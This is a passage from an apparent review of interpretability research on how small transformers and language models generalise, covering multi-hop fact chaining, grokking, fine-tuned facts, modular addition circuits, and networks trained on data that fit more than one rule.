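The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 single facts and on many chains made from 95 percent of them. The other 5 percent appeared in training only as single facts. In the main experiment, each fact in the 95 percent was the second step of 7.2 training chains on average. The tests used new chains, made either entirely from the 95 percent or entirely from the other 5 percent.

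After about 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99 percent of the training data right but at most 9.2 percent of new chains of facts from the 95 percent. With roughly 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of those new chains right. Researchers call this kind of delay grokking, and small networks trained on modular addition show it too. The network never improved on chains of held-apart facts, even after 2 million steps. Larger networks needed fewer steps but followed the same pattern.

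Wang and colleagues traced what had changed by checking which token the activations favoured at each layer and by patching in activations from slightly different prompts. In the fully trained network, the early layers combine h and r₁ to find the bridge entity. By layer 5, the bridge entity is present at the position of r₁, while the position of r₂ still contains only the second relation. The later layers then combine the two to find t. At the start of the long delay, the network already had activations for the bridge entity, but they hardly affected the answer, so the network had probably memorised its training chains as separate facts.

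The proposed explanation for the switch from memorising to chaining is that chaining takes less storage. Memorising requires storing 40,000 single facts and 273,600 training chains, or 313,600 entries. A network that chains needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 entries. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours solutions that need less storage, and the switch happened sooner when the penalty was stronger. It also happened sooner when there were more training chains per fact, but not when the world was larger with the same ratio of chains to facts.

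### Where the second fact has to be

Suppose Ann's mother is Beth, who also coaches Ann's team, and Beth's employer is Carol. The network has learned these facts separately and is given "Ann's mother's employer is" to complete.

The early layers find Beth from "Ann" and "mother". Only then can the network look up Beth's employer, so this second lookup must take place in the later layers. But when the network learned the sentence "Beth's employer is Carol", Beth was in the input, and the early layers could do the lookup. That sentence gives training no reason to put a copy of the fact in the later layers. A chain that passes through Beth does:

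| Training text | What the early layers must store | What the later layers must store |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's mother is Beth | Ann's mother → Beth | |
| Ann's coach is Beth | Ann's coach → Beth | |
| Beth's employer is Carol | Beth's employer → Carol | |
| Ann's coach's employer is Carol | | Beth's employer → Carol |

The network can answer the question about Ann's mother if its training data includes the fourth line and enough similar chains to make it stop memorising. If the data includes no chain that ends in Beth's employer, the network fails, although it can state each fact on its own. Wang and colleagues found the correct bridge entity and the second relation in the layer 5 activations on held-apart chains, just as on the chains the network solved, but the second lookup was missing.

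Both facts in their failed chains were held apart, so accuracy alone could not show which one mattered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment with mixed chains. Their network learned to handle chains in which only the first fact was held apart, but stayed near chance whenever the second was. They also replaced the layer-5 activations for a bridge entity with activations for the same entity from another fact, such as using "Beth" from "Ann's coach" for "Ann's mother". The network kept the right answer after this swap more often as training went on, and the improvement coincided with its success on new chains. The later layers can evidently use the bridge entity regardless of which fact the early layers got it from.

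### Comparing two attributes

The same kind of network does not have this problem with comparisons. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities 20 attributes, such as age, each with one of 20 ordered values. They trained the network on all of these facts individually, and on comparisons that used only 90 percent of them. After long training, the network also compared entities correctly when both values came from the other 10 percent.

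To decide whether Ann is older than Beth, the network can look up both ages at the same time, each at the position of the person's name. The tracing experiments found both ages in layer 5 and found that later layers compared them. A held-apart age needs no second copy because the network already learned it as a single fact in the early layers. In the city example, the equivalent is a new town whose latitude the network has stored where the later layers read it for the comparison.

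Whether a fact generalises therefore depends on where training stored it and which computations can access it there. The result is weaker evidence that the model learned a general way to order values. With 20 values, there are only 400 ordered pairs per attribute, and the training comparisons covered each pair about 16 times on average. The held-apart facts combined people and values in new ways but used no new values, so the later layers could have compared them by looking up pairs. A test with values that never appeared together in training would distinguish such a lookup from a general comparison.

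### Sharing weights between early and later layers

If the problem is that the later layers lack a second copy of the facts, giving the early and later layers the same weights should fix it. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers identical to the first four, and the network began to solve held-apart chains, though it learned them much more slowly than other chains.

Zhang and colleagues tested this "looped" design more widely, with two types of network and with both artificial symbols and sentences based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. The table gives the percentages of new chains solved:

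| Network and data | Only the first fact held apart | Only the second held apart | Both held apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama-style, symbols | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-style, sentences | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama-style, sentences | 98 | 74 | 62 |

For shared weights to help, the internal result "Beth" must also resemble the early layers' representation of the word "Beth", or the later layers won't find the entry. The cosine similarity between the two sets of activations was almost zero in the ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped one. Zhang and colleagues also improved an ordinary network by training only its later layers on the held-apart facts, with activations instead of words as input. This training included no new chains, which supports the view that the network had lacked a way to look up facts from an internal result.

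Sharing weights does not reliably solve the problem. In the experiments above, a held-apart fact usually began with an entity that had served as a bridge in other training chains, because each entity has 20 facts and on average only one was held apart. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested chains whose bridge entity appeared in no training chain. A standard transformer and a looped one answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then built a looped design that converts the intermediate result back into the entity's input vector before the second pass. Two of its three variants were almost perfect when trained only to predict answers. When the design was trained to predict every token, as language models are, its accuracy on these chains rose and then fell. The failure arose in the second step, although the network could still recall both facts.

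### Two-step questions in pretrained models

The synthetic networks are small and their facts follow no pattern, but studies of pretrained models mostly find the difficulty in the same place. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Press and colleagues, which found that language models often fail a two-step question even when they answer both single questions correctly. They also cite 2024 work by Biran and colleagues, in which models retrieved the bridge entity but the higher layers often did not use it. The failures vary considerably between subjects, however, so a model may chain facts about countries well and facts about people badly. One would expect this if models store a second copy only of facts that often appeared in such chains in the training text.

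Storage cannot be the whole explanation. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) put all the facts in the prompt. Its simplest test has seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three link other people to them (for instance, that Dana was born in the same year as Beth), and the last asks for a birth year that requires following a link. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3 percent. No model did reliably better, including the largest, which had 8 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens. These models did not need a second stored copy of the facts, so they must have lacked a dependable way to follow a link and then look up the result. The study does not cover commercial models, which are larger and have far more training. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can also avoid needing a second copy, because writing "Ann's mother is Beth" makes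 Beth part of the input to the early layers again.

### Facts added by fine-tuning

In some cases, a model can combine a new fact with old ones straight away. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, give the example of a model fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" that correctly answers "Japanese" when asked what language people speak in John Doe's city. They attribute this to a division of labour among the model's components, set up during pretraining. Some components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components send the query that retrieves it, and downstream components process the result, in this case by mapping Tokyo to Japanese.

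Feng and colleagues also report that fine-tuning can store facts in both early and late layers, and that facts generalise differently depending on where they are stored. The circuit for chains may explain why. The model has to retrieve John Doe's city before it can answer the question about language, so that fact must be stored early enough for later layers to use the result. If the model instead learned a new fact about Tokyo, such as the name of its mayor, that fact would have to be in the later layers for the model to name the mayor of John Doe's city.

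*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2026) located fine-tuned facts by transplanting selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one. It found two routes by which a model retrieves a fact such as who starred in a film with Zendaya. The model can add the information to the residual stream while it processes her name, or recall it at the last token, just before answering. Some facts needed only one route, while others needed both. Two models that answer the same direct question equally well may differ in what else they can do with the fact, because later layers can use information added at the name sooner than information recalled at the end.

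The success with Tokyo does not extend to multi-step reasoning in general. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that models struggled to reason in several steps from facts learned in fine-tuning, even after training on similar examples. Models generalised much better when trained on question-and-answer pairs than on articles containing the information, and they retained categories more easily than numbers.

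### Which existing facts support new ones

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tried to predict which facts a model can generalize from. They took a relation that a model had learned in pretraining, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". Then they fine-tuned the model on the labels for some of the places, presented as facts about a novel, in prompts that never mentioned continents. They tested whether a model that had learned to match Paris with the crab would also choose the crab for Munich.

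They did this for 70 relations in 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Before fine-tuning, they measured how accurately a linear probe could read each relation's answers from the activations for a name. This score correlated with the model's later success on new names at 0.87 to 0.92 across the models, so it accounts for roughly four fifths of the variation between relations. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, the numbers of names and answers, and how common the names were. Recall alone correlated with success at only 0.63 to 0.74. A model can name the right answer for every item and still be unable to extend a new pattern based on those answers.

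Part of this close match comes from the design. The probe and fine-tuning both learn from some places which activations go with a label, such as Europe for the probe or the crab for fine-tuning, and both are then tested on other places. The two tasks would give similar scores if fine-tuning did little more than fit a linear rule to activations that were already there. The errors also support this explanation. The three answers the probe ranked highest accounted for 21.5 percent of the fine-tuned models' mistakes, compared with 8.8 percent after the researchers shuffled the mistakes between names. The three answers the original model ranked highest accounted for 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent when shuffled.

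That would be a useful finding about fine-tuning, and it gives probe scores a practical meaning that the studies of places and dates did not establish. But the evidence is correlational, because Mehri and Schütze did not test what happens when they change how linearly a model stores a relation. A model that can sort new names by an old category may also still be unable to use the same facts in a chain of reasoning.

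### Inferring a fact that no document states

In the experiments described so far, the training text stated every fact that a model needed. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues asked whether a model could work out a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. They worried that developers might delete dangerous information from a model's training text but leave enough hints for the model to reconstruct it.

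In one task, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and compass directions between Paris, labelled only as "City 50337", and known cities, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. One distance narrows the location to a circle on the globe. A second leaves two points, and a third usually rules one out. No single training example is enough to identify the city. They used five hidden cities, with about 5,000 examples for each. They added noise to the distances and left out all known cities within 2,000 km, so that the model could not just pick a near neighbour.

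The fine-tuned models could then answer questions such as which country City 50337 is in and what people commonly eat there, without writing out any reasoning. They gave the correct answer consistently more often than the baseline, which was how often a model gave that same answer about a different hidden city. On the training task, their average error for distant cities was 283 km. The error was larger for cities within 2,000 km, perhaps because the models had trouble giving distances shorter than any in their training data.

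The other tasks replaced the city with a coin's bias, a mathematical function, a mixture of functions or a set of hidden binary values. Models trained only on pairs of x and f(x) could sometimes write down a definition of f and compute its inverse. They failed on certain functions, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where both were tested. When GPT-3.5 received up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training on them, it essentially failed to identify the cities. The fine-tuned models therefore probably did not answer by recalling individual examples and combining them.

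Treutlein and colleagues did not look inside the models, so it is unknown how the models identified the city. Fine-tuning may have made the activations for "City 50337" resemble those for "Paris". That single change would improve thousands of distance predictions and let the later layers retrieve the country and the food from facts they already had. It would also explain why the models succeeded on questions so unlike the training examples. Those questions all contained the new name, as the training examples did. If a question instead described the hidden city's capital status or food and asked for its number, a model might do much worse, by analogy with the reversal curse.

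Wang and colleagues trained a small network on a harder version of the comparison task, leaving out the held-apart entities' values and including only some of their comparisons with other entities. The network then compared held-apart entities with each other correctly 99.3 percent of the time, using the same circuit as before. It could also output most of the missing values when prompted for them directly, having inferred them from comparisons alone. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two commercial models from that time, scored between 11 and 37 percent with the facts in their prompts, where guessing would give 33 percent. The small network had an advantage, however, because it had trained on these facts at great length.

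### What happens after an edit

Facts change, and developers may want to correct one without retraining the model. According to Wang and colleagues, one consequence of storing facts without a compact structure is that such updates are hard to propagate to related facts. They cite MQuAKE, a 2023 test by Zhong and colleagues in which edited models answer multi-step questions.

Their circuit shows how an edit could fail to spread. Suppose Ann's mother, Beth, leaves Carol's firm to work for Ann. An edit to the early layers corrects the answer to "Beth's employer is", but the later layers have their own copy of the old fact, so the answer to "Ann's mother's employer is" remains Carol. The reverse question, whom Ann employs, depends on another entry. Changing who Ann's mother is would cause less trouble, because the early layers would produce a different bridge entity and the later layers would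 look up that person's employer, provided they have a copy of it. An edit to Ann's age should spread to every comparison, because comparisons and direct questions read the age from the same place.

In the synthetic world, each fact is the first step of 20 chains and, on average, the second step of another 20. After one edit, a network that had memorised all its chains would need about 40 further corrections. A chaining network would need one, to the copy of the fact in its later layers, and a looped network might need none. Wang and colleagues did not edit any facts, so these are predictions from the circuit. To test them, an experimenter would have to ask about chains and reversals after each edit, because the network would answer any rewording of the edited sentence from the corrected copy.

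## Small models trained on data that fits more than one rule

The taxi networks do not settle whether a better internal map makes a network more reliable, because there were only five and they were trained on different kinds of routes. A cleaner comparison needs many networks that learned from the same data and score equally well on familiar inputs but behave differently on new ones. Researchers can produce these by choosing training data that fits two rules equally well, so that each network could learn either. They then measure an internal property of each network using only familiar inputs, and check whether it predicts which rule the network follows on inputs where the rules give different answers.

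### From memorising to a compact algorithm

Modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, gave an early example of a training set with two solutions. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It could fit these by memorising about 3,800 answers or by learning to add. It memorised first, and soon got every training pair right but did poorly on the rest. It then learned to add, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 percent.

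The finished network adds on dials, much as GPT-J seems to. It turns each number a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113, for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The attention and MLP layers multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b), the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. The network then gives each possible answer c a score close to

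score(c) = Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

where the α_k are fixed weights. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single dial hardly separates the right answer from some wrong ones: for 100 + 20, the dial with k = 14 gives 1 to the right answer, 7, and 0.998 to 15. If all five dials count equally, they add up to 5 for 7 but only 1.4 for 15.

Removing any of the five frequencies made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them. Nanda and colleagues then measured how well the network did throughout training with only these frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised answers. From then until pass 9,400, it gradually came to rely on a calculation using the five frequencies for the training pairs, although test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy jumped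 only afterwards, while the network was losing its memorised answers. A penalty on large weights seems to drive the change, since the calculation needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without this penalty or a similar constraint, the networks never switched.

The internal measurements showed progress before test accuracy did. But the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to measure, and they say they cannot predict when test accuracy will jump.

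The test pairs were also unseen but not out-of-distribution, since they were drawn at random from the same grid as the training pairs, and each number appeared in about 68 training pairs on average. Testing on held-out pairs can show whether a network has memorised its training pairs or learned to add, but not how it adds, because networks that get all 12,769 pairs right give the same answers whichever mechanism they use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different mechanisms for this task.

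### Counting or nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a task in which the rules do disagree on some inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The training data fit two rules:

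- Equal count: the string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- Nested: the string is true if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

| String | o(j) − c(j) after each symbol | Equal count | Nested | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | training |
| `())(((` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | false | false | training |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | true | false | test only |

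The third string has three parentheses of each kind, but its third symbol is a closing parenthesis with no earlier opening one to match. The training data contained no such strings, so a network that only counts could get every training string right. The 1,000 out-of-distribution test strings were all of this kind. A network that labels them all true is counting, and one that labels them all false behaves as the nesting rule requires. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same task to illustrate how networks with perfect training accuracy can implement different algorithms.

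The networks differed in the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads, the penalty on large weights, the random starting weights and the order of the training data. All got at least 99 percent of familiar strings right. Of these networks, 66 labelled every test string true, and 61 of those had a single layer. Another 28 labelled at least 90 percent of the test strings false, but only three labelled all of them false. Changing only the random starting weights or the data order could change the result by more than 90 percentage points.

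Li and colleagues count a network as settled on a rule if it labels at most 20 percent or at least 80 percent of test strings false. Only 53 percent of the networks met this criterion. This suggests a looser pattern than the one they see support for, in which a network either follows a rule or does not, with little in between.

Which rule was simpler depended on the number of layers in the network. The penalty on large weights favoured counting in networks with one or three layers, but nesting in networks with two. One-layer networks never learned nesting, perhaps because checking nesting takes two steps. The first layer can average the symbols up to each position, which shows whether o(j) − c(j) is negative, and mark the positions where it is. A second layer can then collect the marks at the end of the string.

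### A third rule that fits the data

On the test strings, eighteen of the one-layer networks answered true if the string began with an opening parenthesis and false if it began with a closing one, rather than counting parentheses or checking nesting. On familiar strings, this cue alone would give the right answer for all the true ones but only half of the false ones, or 75 percent overall. The networks scored at least 99 percent on those strings, so they must also use something else.

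Li and colleagues suggest that the cue is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have behaved the same way earlier in training. None of the 18 networks was trained with a penalty on large weights, which might have removed the leftover cue.

The researchers did not locate such a circuit, and a simpler account fits the same answers. A network could answer true when the counts are equal and the first symbol opens a parenthesis, and false otherwise. It would make no mistakes on familiar strings. Every test string has equal counts, so its answers there would depend only on the first symbol. The network would use the same rule throughout, so it would not need to suppress the first-symbol cue on familiar strings. If the network works this way, the training data fit a third rule that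 nobody had planned for, which combines two cues to classify every training case correctly.

### Attention heads that track nesting

To predict from a network's internals which rule it would follow, Li and colleagues examined attention at the end marker, where the network produces its label. Each attention head spreads its attention over the earlier positions. Position j is a violation if o(j) < c(j), as the third position is in `())(()`. A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more attention than every other position, or if it gives every violation less. A head is hierarchical if it does this in at least 80 percent of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

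Nearly all hierarchical heads are one of two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more attention to violations. A sign-matching head gives more attention to violations if the last position is a violation, and to the other positions otherwise. For example, in `())(((`, a violation-detecting head attends most to the third position and a sign-matching head attends least to it. Of the networks with hierarchical heads on familiar data, 81 percent had only the sign-matching type, 9 percent only the violation-detecting type and 8 percent both.

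Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head on familiar data labelled more than half of the test strings as the nesting rule requires. Of all the networks that did this, only 68 percent had a detectable hierarchical head.

Li and colleagues also tested the predictors on networks they had set aside. The score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network ranks above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is chance. For the first column, they fitted the predictors on 150 networks and tested them on the other 120. For the second, they set aside all networks with one combination of depth and weight penalty.

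| Predictor | Random split | Unseen combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics on familiar strings | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight penalty | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already trained many similar networks would therefore do better to use the training settings and ignore the internals. The internals become useful when the settings are new. The random split also makes the heads look more predictive than they are, because a third of the networks have only one layer, and one-layer networks never have hierarchical heads or learn nesting.

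The statistics in the middle row of the table predicted slightly better than the hierarchical heads. They include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, and none of them measures nesting. This weakens the link between prediction and understanding, because a researcher can use the signal about the rule in the networks' internals without knowing what any head tracks.

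### Removing a head that predicts the rule

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting check, removing their attention patterns should make networks follow the nesting rule less. Li and colleagues replaced every head's attention with equal attention to all earlier positions. Fewer test strings then got the label that nesting requires in networks with violation-detecting heads, but more did in networks with sign-matching heads. Changing one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions. So although sign-matching heads are more common in networks that follow the nesting rule, they interfere with it.

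One possible explanation is how these heads distribute their attention. Every test string ends with equal counts, so a sign-matching head gives the least attention to violations, the only positions that show the string is not nested. Equal attention gives violations more weight, and the researchers cite a 2023 proof by Wen and colleagues that it is enough to check nesting. The researchers did not test this explanation. They suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a mechanism that malfunctions on new strings.

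The surprising result depends on sorting heads by their behaviour on the test strings, whereas the predictions were based on their behaviour on familiar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on the test strings. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablation tended to reduce nesting for both types. Heads sorted on test strings also go with the nesting rule (94 percent of the networks that have one follow it), so a pattern can accompany a rule and still work against it. But the patterns that predict the rule from familiar data mostly seem to belong to networks whose attention supports it.

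The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effects on familiar and test strings correlated at just 0.24. The correlation would be low anyway, because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed. Li and colleagues propose that backup circuits compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones. Counting is an obvious candidate for the backup in this task, because a network that loses its nesting check can still get every familiar string right by counting. A component can therefore seem unnecessary in every test on familiar data and still determine how the network handles unfamiliar data.

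### Forming English questions

The second group was 79 six-layer transformers, each with about 19 million weights, that turned English statements into questions. In training, a network might see "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" and have to produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" The first auxiliary verb in these training examples was always the main clause's auxiliary, so the network could learn a rule that moves the first auxiliary to the front or a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

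All 79 networks were perfect on familiar sentences and differed essentially only in their random seeds. Li and colleagues looked in the first three layers for heads that, just before the question began, put more than 20 percent of their attention on the main-clause auxiliary. Fifty-nine networks had a head that did this in at least 80 percent of familiar sentences. Of these networks, 76 percent followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and that group made up 85 percent of all the networks that followed the rule.

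These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 networks, or 67 percent, followed the main-clause rule. Predicting that rule for every network would have been right 67 percent of the time, so a precision of 76 percent is a modest improvement. About 40 percent of the networks without such a head followed the rule.

The measurement also doesn't fully justify the head's name, "Main Auxiliary-Detecting". In familiar sentences the main-clause auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would qualify too. Removing these heads changed the networks' choices on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The heads carry some information about the rule, but nothing so far suggests that they implement it.

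### Swapping the roles of words

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the training data to see how this changed a network's mechanism. Their networks saw one example of a pattern and had to complete another. For instance, "sun hat" should continue with "sun" after "cat dog cat" (the ABA pattern), but with "hat" after "cat dog dog" (the ABB pattern). The actual inputs were arbitrary tokens, and the main network was a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small, trained from scratch.

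In this network, three attention heads in an early layer compare the example's third word with the two before it and record whether it plays role A or role B. Earlier work by Yang and colleagues had found such heads, called symbol abstraction heads, in pretrained language models. To test whether the network uses one record of the role for all words, Li and Webb averaged the activations z at the third word over 1,000 ABA prompts, giving ê_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts, giving ê_B. They then changed an ABA prompt's activations at that word, in every layer, to

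z − ê_A + ê_B

and made the opposite change for ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of new prompts on which the network then gives the answer that the other pattern requires. A network that had learned separate associations for each word would have no shared role to swap, so its flip rate should be low.

Li and Webb varied the diversity of the training data in four ways:

| What varied | Flip rate with low diversity | Flip rate with high diversity |
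|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | about 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 upward |
| Share of words tied to one role | about 0% when all are | 98% when none are |
| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100 | close to 100% from 500 upward |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

The networks trained on very few prompts failed completely on new ones, so their low flip rate is expected. The other rows are more informative because those networks handled new prompts of the familiar kind well, but in different ways. But the row for rules reflects two changes, since the ten-rule patterns also had five words instead of three.

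Li and Webb measured the flip rate when accuracy first reached 95 percent. For vocabularies of 50 and 100 words, it was low at that point but rose sharply with much more training. With 50 words, the large transformer (86 million weights) had a flip rate of 0 percent when its accuracy settled, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A transformer with 0.5 million weights already had a flip rate of 96 percent when its accuracy settled. Li and Webb suggest that this network was too small to learn the statistical shortcut. The large transformer's delay resembles the one in modular addition, but Li and Webb trained their networks without a penalty on large weights.

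### Reversing the roles

When every training word is tied to one role, the data fit more than one rule. For example, "cat" and "sun" might only ever appear as A, and "dog" and "hat" only as B. A network can then answer without comparing the words. It can copy the fourth word of the prompt when the third is an A word, and the fifth when the third is a B word. Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by swapping the two groups of words after training. In "dog cat dog, hat sun", the pattern is still ABA and the right answer is "hat", but a network using the shortcut answers "sun" because "dog" was always B in training.

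With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks trained without such ties did well, while those trained with every word tied to a role failed the reversed test. With larger vocabularies, networks passed the test at every level of bias. However, they could have passed without comparing the words, by learning to answer with whichever of the last two words belongs to the same group as the third. This shortcut gives the right answer in the reversed example because "hat" belongs with "dog".

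Li and Webb measured the flip rate and the accuracy on reversed roles in the same networks when they used 100 words, and both fell as more words became tied to a role. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the flip rate predicts accuracy. They measured the flip rate on the reversed prompts themselves, so the result gives little indication of what one could have predicted from familiar prompts. A network that handles reversed roles badly could also score low on both measures for that reason alone. The comparison is across five levels of bias, which may have changed each measure independently. Unlike the parenthesis study, it does not test whether, among networks trained on the same data, those with higher flip rates do better. The reversed-role test also covers only the ties between words and roles, so the evidence on the other three kinds of diversity comes only from the flip rate and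 ordinary accuracy.

The two measures may also give different results for networks with larger vocabularies, which passed the reversed test even when every word was tied to a role. If the flip rate in these networks also fell from 98 percent without ties to about 0 with them, the role swap would fail in networks that handle reversed roles well. If the fall came only from networks with 100 words, the 98 percent is hard to reconcile with the 5 percent that Li and Webb report elsewhere for 100 words and two rules.

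### Networks without attention

Attention seems well suited to comparing words, so Li and Webb tried removing parts of it. They gave each position its own multi-layer perceptron (MLP) weights, made attention use one set of weights instead of the usual three, and replaced its comparison step with a small learned network. With 10,000 words, the first two variants reached a flip rate of 100 percent and the third about 90 percent. Then they trained a plain MLP with no attention, which receives all the words at once. It reached a flip rate of 100 percent in all five runs, although it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach full accuracy. As more words became tied to a role, its flip rate and reversed-role accuracy fell much as the transformer's did.

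A second task, matching people with attributes ("Alice friendly, Bob tall"), gave similar results for the transformer and the perceptron. Li and Webb conclude that the results depend mainly on the diversity of the data, not on the architecture. Nobody knows how the perceptron carries out the task.

In the parenthesis task, by contrast, the architecture affected which rule a network learned. Every LSTM that Li and colleagues trained labelled more than 60 percent of the test strings according to the nesting rule, while the transformers often labelled none of them that way. The two findings are compatible if architecture matters mainly when the data fit more than one rule. With 10,000 freely mixed words, shortcuts based on single words help little, and any network able to learn the task may learn the same kind of solution.

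### The same picture from two different networks

Two networks can also produce the same output for every possible input and still differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input. Plotting the activity of any internal unit over all pixels also produces a picture.

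Kumar and colleagues' main example is a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from small random variations. Nobody set out to make a skull. Its ancestors first became symmetrical, then looked something like a face, and the skull came later. The researchers took a network with the same structure as the one that produced the skull, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, to reproduce the picture, and the two pictures look identical.

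In the Picbreeder network, the units' pictures are symmetrical from the early layers on, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches, and changing a weight distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call this organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms produce things that a single mechanism could have produced, such as the two halves of the face, and entangled because changes to one feature disturb others. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, including in large language models, and that these representations harm generalisation, creativity and further learning.

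The trained network might be orderly in a way the researchers' analysis missed, as has happened with modular multiplication. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use a dense mixture of all frequencies, until an analysis suited to multiplication revealed a few clean ones. The networks turn multiplication into addition by writing each number as a power of a fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Kumar and colleagues address the possibility of hidden order by looking for a better set of directions in the activations and by changing many weights at once along random directions. Still, only the Picbreeder network's skull changed in meaningful ways.

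The experiment provides little evidence about how networks handle unfamiliar inputs, because it includes none. Both networks produce the correct colour for every pixel, and their differences appear only when someone changes their weights. Those differences are relevant to further training, but not to whether a fixed network will answer a new question correctly. The trained network also had little need to learn the symmetry, since its training data included the correct colour for every pixel on both sides. A better test would leave a patch of one cheek out of the training data and see whether the network fills it in from the other cheek. Kumar and colleagues suggest that future work could train a network on several skulls, or even trillions, which might lead it to unify the two halves.

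### What researchers have tested in language models

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models consists of a few prompts. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but counted ten animals when asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They report that GPT-4 does not make this mistake. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. When it failed, it typically changed "am" to "are" or "were" after replacing "I". A list of numbers has no grammar that could conflict with the instruction, so the failure may come from a clash between grammar and the instruction rather than from separate mechanisms for replacing numbers and words. By their own argument, behaviour is also weak evidence here, since the two skulls look the same.

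They also cite other groups' studies of model internals, including those that found narrow rules in Othello-GPT and two addition pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Claude study is evidence both for and against a fractured representation, because the model also reuses one addition feature across very different texts, and a fractured representation would lack such reuse.

Duplication predicts failure more clearly in the networks that chain facts, which failed where the later layers lacked their own copy of a fact. But those were small transformers with invented facts, and no one has run a comparable experiment that measures how fractured a large language model is and then uses that measurement to predict its errors.

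The other methods have been applied only to networks slightly more like large models. The question-formation networks predict the next word, as language models do, but have a vocabulary of only 71 words. Li and Webb's networks developed the symbol abstraction heads found in pretrained models, but not the two other types of head those models use to apply a rule to a new example. Training hundreds of large models on the same ambiguous data would be extremely expensive, and Li and colleagues expect individual heads and random seeds to matter less at that scale. Work on pretrained models therefore mostly compares different questions put to one model and tries to predict which it will get wrong.

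## Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs from a model's internals

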